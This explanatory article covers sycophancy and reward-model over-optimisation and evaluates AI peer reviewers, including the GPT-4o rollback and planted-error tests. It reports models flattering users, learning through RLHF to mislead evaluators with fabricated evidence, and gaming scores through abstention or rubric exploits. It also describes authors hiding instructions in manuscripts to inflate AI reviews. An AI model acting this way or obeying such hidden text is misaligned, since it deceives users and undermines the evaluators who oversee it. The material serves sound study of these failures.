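Raters' preferences explain only part of sycophancy. Sharma and colleagues found that Claude 2 was already sycophantic before developers began training it against the reward model, so earlier stages of training probably contributed. Some forms of sycophancy became more common during that training, and it didn't remove the others.

Developers also use LLM judges in place of human raters, and these judges can favour flattery more than people do. When Bharadwaj and colleagues compared ordinary answers with flattering rewrites, LLM judges chose the flattering version about 75–85% of the time, while people chose it about 50% of the time.

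Bhattacharjee and colleagues tested whether the instructions given to an LLM judge could make a model trained on its scores more sycophantic. When the judge was told to reward values such as empathy and supportiveness, the small model they trained agreed inappropriately 2.95 percentage points more often than one whose judge was told to play those values down. The researchers had selected values likely to have this effect. Values picked at random increased sycophancy in some cases and reduced it in others, so the experiment shows only that a judge's instructions can cause sycophancy, not that they usually do.

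Sycophancy can also increase without any further training. When the same researchers placed a profile of the user directly before the question, inappropriate agreement rose by 6.97 percentage points on average across 14 models. The profile directly caused this increase, but the models may have learned to adapt to information about a user because raters rewarded them for doing so.

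## What happens when a system is trained to win the predicted verdict?

A program that forecasts court rulings doesn't influence which cases come to court, but a chatbot trained against a reward model writes the answers that the reward model scores. Training makes high-scoring answers more common, including any kind that the reward model overrates. The reward model can therefore be accurate on the answers it learned from and still be wrong about much of what the chatbot later writes.

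The physics teacher's failure to notice wrong units affected only 10% of students' answers. Suppose the school trains a second program to write exam answers, using marks predicted by the program that copied the teacher's marking. Nothing in the second program's training rewards correct units, so every answer it writes could have wrong ones. The first program would still pass them, as the teacher would.

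Developers usually select for a high score in one of two ways. In *best-of-n* selection, a model writes *n* answers and a program keeps the highest-scoring one. In *reinforcement learning*, training changes the model so that it writes high-scoring answers more often.

### How much of a high score is quality?

Suppose an answer's predicted score is its quality plus an error. The error combines the raters' biases, such as a preference for confident prose, with the reward model's mistakes in predicting the raters. Suppose also that quality and error are independent, that both follow a normal distribution (a bell curve) and that both average zero. For an answer with a score of *s*,

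expected quality = *s* × Var(quality) / (Var(quality) + Var(error))

where Var is the variance, a measure of how widely something varies. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, give a version of this formula. If quality and error have equal variances, nothing distinguishes their contributions to the sum, so on average each accounts for half of a high score. An answer that scores 4 has an expected quality of 2. If the error's variance is four times as large as quality's, only a fifth of the score is quality.

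When quality and error have equal variance, the higher-scoring of two random answers is the better one 75% of the time. The errors average zero across all answers, but the average is positive among the winners, because an answer is more likely to win when the error raises its score. The table shows what happens on average as we choose from more answers, measured in standard deviations of quality.

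| Answers to choose from | Winner's score (normal errors) | Winner's quality (normal errors) | Winner's quality (rare, large errors) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 2.2 | 1.1 | 1.5 |
| 100 | 3.5 | 1.8 | 2.3 |
| 1,000 | 4.6 | 2.3 | 1.4 |
| 10,000 | 5.4 | 2.7 | 1.5 |

If we could select by quality itself, the best of 100 answers would have a quality of 2.5 instead of 1.8. When the errors are normally distributed, the score overstates the improvement, but choosing from more answers always improves quality.

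### When does selecting harder make answers worse?

The last column of the table differs only in the error, which is zero for 999 answers in 1,000 and +10 for the remaining one. A set of 10 or 100 answers rarely contains one of these overrated answers, so selection works well. A set of 1,000 contains at least one 63% of the time, and an overrated answer then wins even if its quality is poor. A set of 10,000 contains about ten, and selection picks the best of them, so quality recovers slightly.

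Selecting answers by their scores can fail if larger and larger scoring errors keep turning up as we look at more answers. A distribution is *heavy-tailed* if extreme values are rare but much less rare than under a normal distribution. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that if the error is independent of quality and has a sufficiently heavier tail than quality, the expected quality of answers above a score threshold falls back to the average as the threshold rises, so selection stops helping. If the error's tail is light enough and quality has no upper limit, expected quality keeps rising.

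Developers often penalise a model for moving too far from its original behaviour, but Kwa and colleagues show that this penalty can fail when the reward model's errors are heavy-tailed. A model could raise its average score a lot while barely changing its behaviour by very rarely writing an answer that the reward model greatly overrates. The two public reward models they tested appeared to have light tails, but they warn that future ones may not, and that errors probably aren't independent of quality in practice.

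Goodhart's law is the saying that a measure ceases to be a good measure when it becomes a target. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, distinguish a weak form, in which optimizing the measure further doesn't help the real goal, from a strong form, in which it does harm. They prove that the error's tail determines which form applies. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, drop the assumption of independence and give an example in which a heavy-tailed error still causes harm.

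Quality can also fall without any extreme errors, if raising the score uses up resources needed for quality. Suppose a writer has 10 minutes to divide between checking facts and polishing the prose. Each activity improves the answer by the square root of the minutes spent on it, but the score counts only polish.

| Minutes polishing | Minutes checking | Score | Quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8 | 1.4 | 4.2 |
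| 5 | 5 | 2.2 | 4.5 |
| 10 | 0 | 3.2 | 3.2 |

At first, a higher score comes with higher quality, because the prose needed work. After the halfway point, each extra minute of polish reduces accuracy more than it improves style. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (2021) proves more generally that when resources are limited and a score omits some of the things people care about, optimisation that settles at a fixed point drives the omitted things to their minimum.

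An imperfect score needn't cause any of these problems. A reward model that rates every answer exactly 2 points too high still ranks the answers correctly. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) gives an example of this kind and summarises work by Khalaf and colleagues on how true quality can change as selection gets stronger. Depending on the conditions, quality can rise throughout, rise and then fall, fall from the start, or fall and then recover.

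### Experiments on over-optimisation

*Over-optimisation* means raising a predicted score so far that the quality it represents stops improving or gets worse. Measuring it requires knowing the true quality of a very large number of answers. Because asking people is expensive, Gao and colleagues used a large "gold" reward model in place of human raters. They trained smaller "proxy" reward models on 90,000 of the gold model's choices between pairs of answers. They then optimised answers for the proxy score and measured how the gold score changed.

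The gold score first rose and then fell, while the proxy's score kept climbing. Two formulas fitted the gold score well:

best-of-*n*: gain = *d*(*α* − *βd*)

reinforcement learning: gain = *d*(*α* − *β* ln *d*)

Here *d*, the square root of a statistic called the KL divergence, measures how far the chatbot's answers have moved from what it originally wrote. The constant *α* reflects how fast the gold score rises at first, and *β* how strongly over-optimisation pulls it down. With best-of-*n*, the gold score peaks at *d* = *α*/(2*β*) and falls back to its starting value at twice that distance, *d* = *α*/*β*. With reinforcement learning, the formula gives a return to the starting value at about 2.7 times the distance of the peak.

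Larger proxies and more data raised the gold score that selection could reach. Proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were barely better than chance. Penalising the chatbot for moving away from its original behaviour worked no better than stopping training early, though Gao and colleagues thought this might depend on their settings.

They attribute most of the fall to answers unlike any the proxy had learned from. For example, if longer answers were always better in the training data, a proxy may keep rewarding length well after it has stopped helping. Over-optimisation doesn't require a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement-learning formula also fits methods that train a chatbot directly on preferences.

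The gold model's score is an evaluator's verdict, so these experiments measure what happens when a proxy mispredicts the evaluator. They leave out the evaluator's mistakes, and Gao and colleagues call this omission their main limitation. For example, a chatbot trained against a perfect copy of a rater who favours flattery would show no over-optimisation in this setup.

A newer study asks how much improvement a given amount of data can support. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and up to 300,000 comparisons. They conclude that the best achievable gain grows roughly as

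√min(ln *M*, *K*)

where *M* is the number of comparisons and *K* is the KL divergence that the developer allows. Once *K* exceeds about ln *M*, moving further from the original model brings no more improvement and risks over-optimisation. More data helps, but very slowly. By this formula, doubling the gain that 1,000 comparisons can support would take 1,000⁴ comparisons, or a trillion.

The predicted growth with *M* fitted the experiments closely, although plain ln *M* fitted almost as well. The prediction also held when random noise reversed a third of the labels. Since these errors were random, the test doesn't show what systematic errors would do.

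Some scores become misleading much sooner. *Better Call Reward* (2026) describes a model trained by reinforcement learning to answer legal questions. Its score rose, but its accuracy on 320 test questions fell by 43 percentage points. It no longer correctly answered 141 questions it had previously got right, and it gained only 4. Its answers also became 86 words longer and contained more citations and legal jargon. The paper's subtitle calls the behaviour "strategic abstention", so the model may have avoided answering some of the questions it no longer got right. The score had almost no correlation with correctness during training, so this is a warning about badly chosen scores more than about reward models in general.

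Models trained against LLM judges can also learn to exploit the judges' mistakes. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) and *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) both study this problem.

### What does averaging several evaluators remove?

If one evaluator has errors that a system can exploit, an obvious remedy is to average the scores of several. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, work out when this helps. Suppose each evaluator's error has a part that all the evaluators share and a part of its own, and that these parts are independent. If *J* evaluators have separate errors of the same size, the average score has an error variance of

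Var(shared) + Var(separate) / *J*

Adding evaluators shrinks only the second term. In the selection model, suppose quality and each evaluator's error both have a variance of 1. The table shows how much of a high average score is due to quality.

| Evaluators averaged | All error separate | Half shared, half separate | All error shared |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 4 | 80% | 62% | 50% |
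| 100 | 99% | 66% | 50% |

When evaluators share half of their error variance, a third of a high average score is still error, even with 100 evaluators. A system trained on the average gains little by exploiting one evaluator's quirks, but it can still exploit a mistake they all make.

Disagreement between evaluators doesn't reveal shared errors. If all five evaluators overrate an answer by 3 points, the differences between their scores are the same as if they had rated it correctly. Afrin and Shihab prove that no one can distinguish the two cases from the scores alone, since the answer might really be 3 points better. Finding a shared error requires an outside check, such as an answer key.

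Afrin and Shihab also tested real automated evaluators. In one test, four of them together reduced error only as much as about 1.5 independent evaluators would have. If every pair's errors were equally correlated, that correlation would be about 0.56, and no number of similar evaluators could reduce error as much as two independent ones. The true figure may be higher than 1.5, because they measured errors against another learned evaluator, and any random error in its scores looks like an error that all four share.

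Another test used maths problems with known correct answers. A small language model wrote 32 answers to each of 120 problems, and the evaluators' scores were used to pick one answer per problem. Picking the answer with the highest average score from five evaluators gave a correct answer for 10% of the problems, compared with about 7% for single evaluators. At least one of the 32 answers was correct for about 37% of the problems. More complex ways of combining the scores did not clearly beat the plain average. The test covered one task and one weak model, so other panels may do better or worse.

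### Training that made people approve wrong answers

Fooling a reward model would matter less if people still caught the mistakes. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested whether they do. (RLHF stands for reinforcement learning from human feedback, which usually means training against a reward model.) They chose two tasks with known answers:

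- **Reading:** a model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. 35 people, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, had three minutes to decide which answer was right.
- **Programming:** a model wrote a program to solve a problem. Ten students with programming experience had ten minutes to decide whether it worked, and could run their own tests.

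For reading, the researchers trained one version of the model using a general reward model based on Chatbot Arena votes, and another using one based on people's judgments of similar arguments. For programming, they scored each program on whether it passed the two simplest tests, because people in a pilot study had relied on a few simple tests. Evaluators then judged answers from before and after training without knowing which were which, and earned more for correct judgments.

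| Task and training score | Rise in approval (points) | Evaluators' error rate, before and after | Wrong answers they approved, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, general reward model | 9.4 | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Reading, task-specific reward model | 6.0 | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Programming, two simplest tests | 14.3 | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Evaluators approved more answers after training in all three cases, but the answers were hardly more often correct. With the task-specific reward model, evaluators were wrong more than half the time after training. They hadn't become careless. They used the full three minutes on the reading task both before and after the model was trained, and spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs. The trained reading models wrote more consistent arguments for wrong answers and made up more convincing evidence.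 The trained programming model's faulty programs were harder to read and more often passed the evaluators' own tests.

The researchers also trained models on correctness itself. These models gave more correct answers, and their wrong answers misled people far less often. This suggests that the flawed scores caused the problem, not reinforcement learning as such.

### Did the experiment represent normal training?

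Aaryan Chandna, Lukas Fluri and Micah Carroll examined the study's code and argue, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, that the reading experiment made it almost impossible for the model to succeed honestly. The passages averaged about 5,000 tokens (words or parts of words), but the code cut them to about 482 before passing them to the model. GPT-4o, which the critics used as a check, classified more than 86% of the shortened passages as not containing enough information to answer the question. The reward model received no passage. When the critics reran the training, the model chose the same answer letter about 98% of the time, whatever the question.

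They then repeated the training with the general reward model. This time they showed both models the whole passage, switched to a newer language model and had it reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. When part of the text was missing again, with the other changes still in place, accuracy stayed close to chance. But it didn't fall as the score rose, so the original decline may have depended partly on the older model or its instructions.

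Wen and colleagues replied that the reward models' flaws were deliberate. They said that raters with little time can't check a long document either, and that smaller developers often shorten texts to save computing power. The critics answered that the paper never mentioned these limits and presented its setup as standard practice.

The selection model helps explain the dispute. A model that can't read the passage has little control over whether its answer is right, and a reward model that can't read it can't reward the right answer, so training can improve almost nothing except persuasiveness. When a model is given the whole passage, it can raise its score by being right.

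The critics didn't repeat the human evaluations, the programming experiment or the training with the task-specific reward model. They found that about 30% of the programming problems were also cut short, but they would be somewhat surprised if this explained most of the programming result. So the study is good evidence that training can make people approve more wrong answers when the score can't detect errors, but weak evidence about how often this happens when the model and the reward model both have the information they need.

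### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, on April 24, 2025, and started withdrawing it four days later. About 500 million people used ChatGPT each week at the time. The update flattered users and also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

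OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals, including whether answers are correct, helpful and safe. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, and changed how the model used memory and more recent data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. The company also said that users' feedback can favour agreeable answers.

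The tests before launch gave conflicting results:

- **Offline evaluations**, which run a model on fixed sets of questions, generally looked good. None of the tests required for launch measured sycophancy.
- **A/B tests**, which give the new version to a small share of users, suggested that those users liked it.
- **Expert testers** said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. Some worried about its tone and style, but none explicitly reported sycophancy.

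OpenAI launched the update because users had responded positively, and later called the launch the wrong decision. The A/B tests relied partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, the same kind of feedback that the update had added to training. If users tend to reward flattery, that error affects both the training and the test, so a good test result is weak evidence that the training went well. The expert testers' judgments were less precise, but they didn't depend on users' clicks.

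By Sunday, April 27, OpenAI had concluded that the model wasn't behaving as intended. It changed the model's standing instructions that night, and on Monday it began a rollback to the previous version that took about 24 hours. OpenAI's first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, said the company had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and not enough on how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time.

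Neither account gives figures for how much more sycophantic the model became or reports a test that removed one change at a time, so we can't tell how much the clicks contributed. OpenAI said it would add tests for sycophancy to its launch process and let concerns about a model's behaviour block a launch, even when A/B tests look good.

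## Do AI reviewers find a paper's faults or forecast its score?

OpenAI's tests before launch showed that users liked the new model but didn't measure whether it told them the truth. Developers can make a similar mistake if they test an AI reviewer only by comparing its scores with those of human reviewers. That comparison is easy because some conferences publish their reviews. Checking whether the system finds a paper's mistakes is harder, because it requires papers whose mistakes are already known.

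### How far do two committees agree?

In 2014 and 2021, NeurIPS sent a random tenth of its submissions to two separate committees. Cortes and Lawrence (2021), who ran the first experiment, revisit it in *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review*. Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues (2023) report the second in *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary*.

| | 2014 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|
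| Papers reviewed twice | 166 | 882 |
| Papers on which the committees disagreed | 43 (26%) | 203 (23%) |
| Kappa, calculated from the published counts | 0.33 | 0.34 |
| Accepted papers that the other committee rejected | 49% | 51% |
| Correlation between the committees' average scores | 0.55 | 0.59 |

The committees did better than chance, but they agreed least about the best papers. In 2021 one committee picked 29 papers for special presentation and the other picked 25, but only 3 were on both lists. *The Review Lottery* (2026) simulated second committees from ICLR's review records, and one of its settings reproduced the 23% from 2021.

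If every paper had one correct decision, the committees' average error rate was at least 11.5%, half their 23% disagreement rate. But many of these papers could reasonably have been either accepted or rejected. When Beygelzimer and colleagues excluded cases that a committee had marked as borderline, the disagreement rate fell to 16%.

Few of the disagreements seem to have resulted from a definite mistake in the paper. In the 2021 experiment, NeurIPS accepted any paper that either committee wanted to accept, unless it had a "fatal flaw". This exception excluded only four papers, and the committees argued over whether flaws in two others were fatal. Both committees could have missed the same error in other papers, though.

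Cortes and Lawrence split each 2014 score into the paper's quality as all reviewers saw it, the reviewer's general leniency and the reviewer's personal opinion of that paper. After they removed leniency, about half of the variation in scores came from personal opinion. They warn against treating agreement as the goal, because two committees that both accepted the papers with the longest reference lists would agree perfectly but choose badly. Some errors are unavoidable, and they would rather have committees make different ones, because a shared error shuts out the same kind of paper every time. A conference that relied on one AI reviewer for every paper would run that risk.

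These experiments also imply a limit on how well any system can match reviewers' scores. Suppose each committee's average score is the sum of a part both committees share and independent noise that is equally large for both. A system that predicted the shared part perfectly would then correlate with either committee's scores at √0.59, or about 0.77.

### What citations add

Citations are a measure of a paper that doesn't come from its reviewers. Cortes and Lawrence looked up citations for the 2014 papers seven years later. The correlation between scores and citations was almost zero (0.05) among the 414 accepted papers and 0.22 among the 680 rejected papers they could trace. One rejected paper had more citations than all but two of the accepted ones.

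They conclude that the reviewers were good at identifying poor papers and bad at identifying good ones. Selection may explain some of that contrast, because nearly all accepted papers had high scores, and a narrow range of scores tends to weaken correlations. Reviewers' confidence predicted citations better than their scores did (a correlation of 0.25 among accepted papers), perhaps because clear writing makes reviewers more confident and also attracts readers.

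*Pre-review to Peer review* (Akella, Siravuri and Rohatgi, December 2025) compared human reviewers' scores and AI scores with later citations. Nine open-weight models reviewed papers from a collection of about 28,000. Their scores correlated only weakly with the human reviewers' scores, at around 0.15 at best. But the scores of one model, gpt-oss-120b, correlated with citations over five years at 0.21, compared with 0.14 for the human scores.

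The citations suggest that this model's scores contained some information the reviewers' scores lacked. If we judged the model only by how well it matched reviewers, we would conclude that its scores were nearly worthless.

However, the result is weak evidence that the model judged the papers better. Both correlations are small. The papers had to be at least five years old to have five years of citations, so the model's training data may have included them and later papers that praised them, an advantage the human reviewers did not have.

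Citations also measure influence, not correctness. Researchers may cite a paper because its topic is popular or its dataset is convenient, and they may keep citing a flawed paper after its authors retract it. Acceptance also brings a paper more readers, so citations partly depend on the verdict. Akella and colleagues add that citations can undervalue disruptive work, which takes longer to win recognition. Both human reviewers and models gave such work lower scores, and the correlation between disruptiveness and score was stronger for gpt-oss-120b (−0.21) than for the reviewers (−0.09). A conference that chose papers by this model's scores might gain citations but lose some of its most original work.

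### Matching reviewers' scores

Akella and colleagues also found that the models' scores were far too high. Their averages ranged from about 7.6 to 9.0 out of 10, usually 3 to 5 points above the reviewers'. The models were off by about 4.5 to 6.2 points on papers that reviewers had scored below 3, but by only about 0.6 to 1.0 on papers scored above 7. A program that gave every paper an 8 would produce the same pattern, so the smaller errors don't show that the models were good at recognising strong papers.

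Telling gpt-oss-120b how to use the scale and letting it reason for longer cut its average error from 1.9 points to 1.1, but Akella and colleagues say this didn't improve its alignment with human judgments. A model can get closer to reviewers' scores just by marking every paper lower, without getting better at telling which papers the reviewers preferred.

Newer models do better on the broad decision. In *How Closely Do LLM Reviews Align with Human Peer Review?* (August 2026), Camelo-Guerrero and Diaz-Rodriguez had three of these models review 300 submissions to ICLR 2026. A third had been rejected, a third accepted as posters and a third accepted as talks, which are more prestigious. The researchers matched the three groups by topic, removed the decision from each file and turned off web search.

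| Median score | Rejected | Poster | Talk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human reviewers (average for each paper) | 4.0 | 5.3 | 6.5 |
| GPT-5.4 | 4 | 6 | 6 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 4 | 6 | 6 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6 | 8 | 8 |

All three models scored accepted papers higher than rejected ones, but none separated talks from posters. This may not reflect poor judgment, because the human scores had helped determine which papers became talks and so were bound to fit the categories better than the models' scores. Also, if ICLR's committees are like those at NeurIPS, a different committee would have chosen mostly different papers for special presentation.

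The models' success with the broader decision may also be less impressive than it looks. Alharbi (2026), in *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?*, notes that the public file of an accepted ICLR 2026 paper is the final version, which the authors could revise after review. The public file of a rejected paper is the version reviewers saw. If Camelo-Guerrero and Diaz-Rodriguez used the public files, their models compared improved papers with unimproved ones. For his study, Alharbi searched the Internet Archive for the original versions of accepted papers and recovered 16.

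The written criticisms also differed, with the models complaining more often that a paper lacked comparisons with existing methods and people more often raising how much computation a method needed. We can't tell from either difference who was right. *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation* (2026) adds that small, undocumented choices in how researchers set up a model can change its measured performance as a reviewer.

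### Planting errors in papers

Researchers can test whether an AI reviewer notices mistakes by planting errors in a paper and checking whether the review mentions them. The *detection rate* is the share of planted errors that the reviewer finds. The *false-alarm rate* is how often it reports a fault where there is none. The detection rate means little without the false-alarm rate, since a reviewer that called every sentence wrong would find every planted error.

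Xi, Rao and colleagues (2025), in *FLAWS*, built their test from papers accepted at ICML, another large machine-learning conference:

1. GPT-5 or Gemini 2.5 Pro listed each paper's main claims.
2. The same model rewrote one or more passages so that a claim no longer held.
3. Fresh copies of that model threw out changes that were not real errors or were too obvious. They then looked for the remaining errors, and the researchers discarded any that they found.
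4. The researchers kept one error per altered paper, which left 713 altered papers.

People who checked 118 of the planted errors judged 110 of them valid. Five models then read the altered papers and each listed up to ten suspicious passages, with the most serious first. GPT-5 did best, listing the planted error in 39.1% of the papers and ranking it first in 9.0%. Gemini 2.5 Pro listed it in 19.8%, the lowest rate of the five.

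Step 3 makes the test unusually hard because it removes every error that the inserting model caught. About 5% of GPT-5's errors remained. So the 39.1% is not an estimate of how many ordinary mistakes GPT-5 would catch, and later models would probably find more.

Xi and colleagues give no false-alarm rate, but they report how many passages each model listed: about 8.5 per paper for GPT-5 and about 3.8 for Gemini. For every planted error found, a person would have to check about 22 passages from GPT-5 or 19 from Gemini. Much of GPT-5's lead therefore came from listing more passages. Some of the other passages may have contained genuine mistakes that ICML's reviewers had missed, so they may not all have been false alarms.

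Alharbi planted 145 errors in 55 submissions to ICLR 2026. The errors were contradictions proposed by a language model, such as a 2.5-fold speed-up in the abstract when the results still gave 2.25-fold. Alharbi left the conflicting evidence in place and checked that a reader could detect each error. When asked for an ordinary review, two open-weight models, Qwen2.5-VL and Pixtral Large, found 12.1% of the errors. They found none of the reversed trends, such as a claim that accuracy fell when the tables showed it rising.

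He reports no false-alarm rate, but the reviews contained some fabrications. Half of the reviews written without access to the figures described them anyway. Supplying the figures made the reviews more generous and less likely to catch errors. These models are well behind the current best, so the detection rates are better evidence of the danger of trusting a fluent review than of what AI can now do.

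*Beyond Imitation* (Teo, Yamada and colleagues, October 2026) reports a larger test, with 1,164 contradictions planted in 257 papers from five conferences. Gemini 2.5 Pro first mapped which statements in each paper supported which claims, so the researchers could plant errors at different distances from the main claims and check whether systems caught the most damaging ones. A language model judged whether each review had identified the error. It almost never reported a match for papers with no planted error, but it missed some genuine matches.

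Their own system reads the paper three times before it writes a review. With four reviews per paper, it found more than 70% of the contradictions in main claims, about four times as many as the next best system. Planted contradictions may be easier to spot than natural ones, since human raters thought 34% of a sample didn't fit smoothly with the surrounding sentences.

Teo and colleagues therefore also tested the system on papers that their authors had withdrawn from a public archive, with a note explaining the mistake. These errors were real, and an author's admission is about as close to ground truth as peer review gets. The system raised a problem similar to the one in the note for only 26% of these papers. That figure isn't directly comparable with the 70%, because many of the withdrawn papers were in mathematics and physics and some notes were too vague to match.

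The closest available estimate of a false-alarm rate comes from a trial in which researchers uploaded their own manuscripts. They agreed with 56 of the 82 weaknesses the AI identified and they rated (68%), and with 92% of the strengths. Authors are not neutral about their own papers, so some of the criticisms they rejected were probably right. They also tended to find harsher reviews less helpful. Training an AI reviewer on authors' approval could therefore make it criticise less, much as training a chatbot on users' clicks can make it flatter them.

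### Asking for a review or asking for errors

The wording of the request greatly affects how many faults an AI reviewer finds. Alharbi changed only the prompt, adding an instruction to check the paper's numbers, figures and claims against one another, and detection rose from 12.1% to 22.2%. Xi and colleagues cite an earlier study of 13 papers in which GPT-4 also did better when asked to find errors than when asked for a review.

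Biswas, Schoepp and colleagues (2026) got a similar result in *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* with a more elaborate system that they built for AAAI-26, a large AI conference. The system examines a paper's story, presentation, evaluations, correctness and significance in five separate stages. It can run code to check calculations and search the web for related work. It then drafts a review, criticises the draft and revises it.

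A single request for a review found 43% of the 783 errors that a language model had planted in papers from the previous year's conference, and the full system found 64%. For errors of correctness, the rate rose from 61% to 76%. Some of this gain may come from the full system's extra computing time and tools rather than its narrower questions.

The system can also find errors and then leave them out of the final review. Its significance stage caught 53% of significance errors, but the final reviews mentioned only 45%.

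A model asked for a general review may find fewer errors because it will write something similar to human reviews, which spend much of their space on clarity and novelty. But a model told to look for errors may also report more errors that don't exist. None of these comparisons measured false alarms, so we don't know how much of the extra detection came from better checking and how much from flagging more things as errors.

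### Do the two abilities go together?

Teo and colleagues tested four systems both ways. One was the automated reviewer from The AI Scientist, a program that writes complete research papers. The reviewer fills in the NeurIPS review form, criticises its own answers and combines several reviews into one. To put the four systems on the same scale, the researchers used GPT-4.1 to estimate the score implied by the text of each review.

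| System | Correlation with human scores (NeurIPS, ICML, ICLR) | Withdrawn papers: raised a similar problem | Withdrawn papers: exact match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teo and colleagues' system | 0.45, 0.43, 0.59 | 26% | 16% |
| The AI Scientist's reviewer | 0.33, 0.44, 0.54 | 14% | 9% |
| LLM-Review | 0.36, 0.17, −0.01 | 5% | 2% |
| AgentReview | 0.17, 0.01, 0.20 | 18% | 6% |

Finding a paper's faults and forecasting its score are only loosely related abilities. The system that found the most errors also had the highest correlation with human scores at two of the three conferences. But AgentReview, which had the weakest correlation with human scores overall, came second at raising problems like the ones that led authors to withdraw their papers. The AI Scientist's reviewer matched human scores almost as well as the top system but found about half as many errors.

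Four systems are too few to settle the question, and they differ in too many ways. The leading system ran on a Claude model, while the others ran on OpenAI's models. When the researchers gave LLM-Review the same Claude model and the full text of each paper, it found many more of the planted contradictions, though still far fewer than the leading system. A stronger model may be better at both tasks, so the two abilities would improve together even if neither depended on the other.

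A developer who chose among the four systems by how closely their reviews resembled human ones would have rejected the system that found the most errors. AgentReview's reviews were the closest to human reviews in meaning, and its criticisms had nearly the same focus. The system that found the most errors concentrated on whether claims were valid, so its reviews were unlike human ones on most measures.

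### What happened when conferences used them

ICLR 2025 used AI to comment on reviews rather than papers. In *Can LLM feedback enhance review quality?*, Thakkar, Yuksekgonul and colleagues (2025) randomly selected about half of nearly 45,000 reviews to be checked by a system of five language models. The system looked for vague criticisms, questions the paper already answered and unprofessional remarks. It then sent private suggestions to the reviewer, who could ignore them.

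Of the reviewers who received suggestions, 26.6% revised their reviews, versus 9.4% of the control group. Two AI researchers compared 100 revised reviews with the originals without knowing which was which, and preferred the revised version 89% of the time. That sample contained only reviewers who had adopted most of the suggestions, so the result doesn't represent the typical effect.

The suggestions had no significant effect on average scores. Acceptance rates were 32.3% for papers with at least one selected review and 30.8% for the rest, a difference that could be due to chance. The trial shows that AI can make reviews more specific, but not whether the reviews became more accurate. The system wasn't designed to add new criticisms, and it seldom pointed out misunderstandings because the researchers required it to be certain and to quote the paper as proof.

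AAAI-26 used Biswas and colleagues' system to give all 22,977 papers in its full review an openly labelled AI review alongside the human ones. The AI reviews took less than a day to produce and cost under $1 each. They contained no score or recommendation and didn't replace any human reviewer.

The organisers received 5,834 survey responses, in which people rated statements about human and AI reviews from −2 to +2. The AI reviews scored better than the human reviews on six of nine criteria, with the largest difference (0.67 points) in identifying technical errors. But respondents thought the AI reviews were more likely to contain technical errors themselves and to dwell on minor issues. In written comments, the most common complaint was weak judgment of a paper's novelty and importance.

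These are opinions about accuracy, not measurements of it. Respondents chose to take part and knew which reviews came from AI. Authors favoured the AI reviews more strongly than committee members did, perhaps partly because the AI never recommended rejecting their papers.

Among committee members, 47% said the AI review had raised concerns a person would have struggled to catch, and 49% said it had missed points a person would probably have caught. Only 14% said it had changed their view of the paper. Every paper received an AI review, so there was no comparison group to show whether the reviews changed or improved any decisions. Conferences have begun to run such comparisons. *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (2026) describes a randomised trial of reviewers' use of language models during the real review process at ICML 2026.

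### Papers written to please the reviewer

Authors can try to influence an AI reviewer by hiding instructions in a manuscript that people won't see but a language model will read. Teo and colleagues tested this on 50 rejected papers. The average score implied by the reviews rose for all four AI reviewers, from 6.9 to 9.3 for LLM-Review and from 7.2 to 7.9 for The AI Scientist's reviewer. The scores that The AI Scientist's reviewer assigned directly rose more, from 6.7 to 8.0.

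Their own system's average score rose only from 7.3 to 8.0 because large changes in both directions partly offset each other. The system detected the hidden text in 8 of the 50 papers and usually treated it as serious misconduct, which lowered those scores. The hidden text strongly influenced many of its other reviews. The system receives each page as both an image and text, which the researchers think helped it detect words that appeared in only one of the two. A conference could compare the two versions before any model reads the paper.

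Some respondents to the AAAI survey worried that authors would openly write to score well with AI reviewers instead of improving the science, which is less clearly cheating than hiding text. Programs that write papers can do this automatically. *AI for Auto-Research* (Kong, Sun and colleagues, 2026) describes a system called ARIS that raised a draft's score from 5.0 to 7.5 overnight through repeated rounds of review and revision. ARIS also ran more than 20 experiments and removed unsupported claims, so the draft itself may have improved. But if an AI reviewer misses most of a paper's serious errors, a writer revising for a higher score has little reason to fix them.

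## How often is an LLM judge right, and how often does it only agree?

Students wrote for automated graders long before researchers did. In 1966 the education researcher Ellis Page began grading essays with a program that predicted human marks from features a computer could count, such as length. Later programs counted many more features, but developers still fitted them to human marks and tested them by how closely they agreed with human readers.

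A program that measures only vocabulary and sentence length can match human marks quite well, because in real students' essays a wide vocabulary and long sentences tend to go with good arguments. In 2014 Les Perelman, a former director of writing at MIT, and a group of students wrote BABEL, a program that turns up to three keywords into grammatical nonsense with rare words and long sentences. A commercial grading program gave one of BABEL's essays, on privacy, 5.4 out of 6, although it contained no argument.

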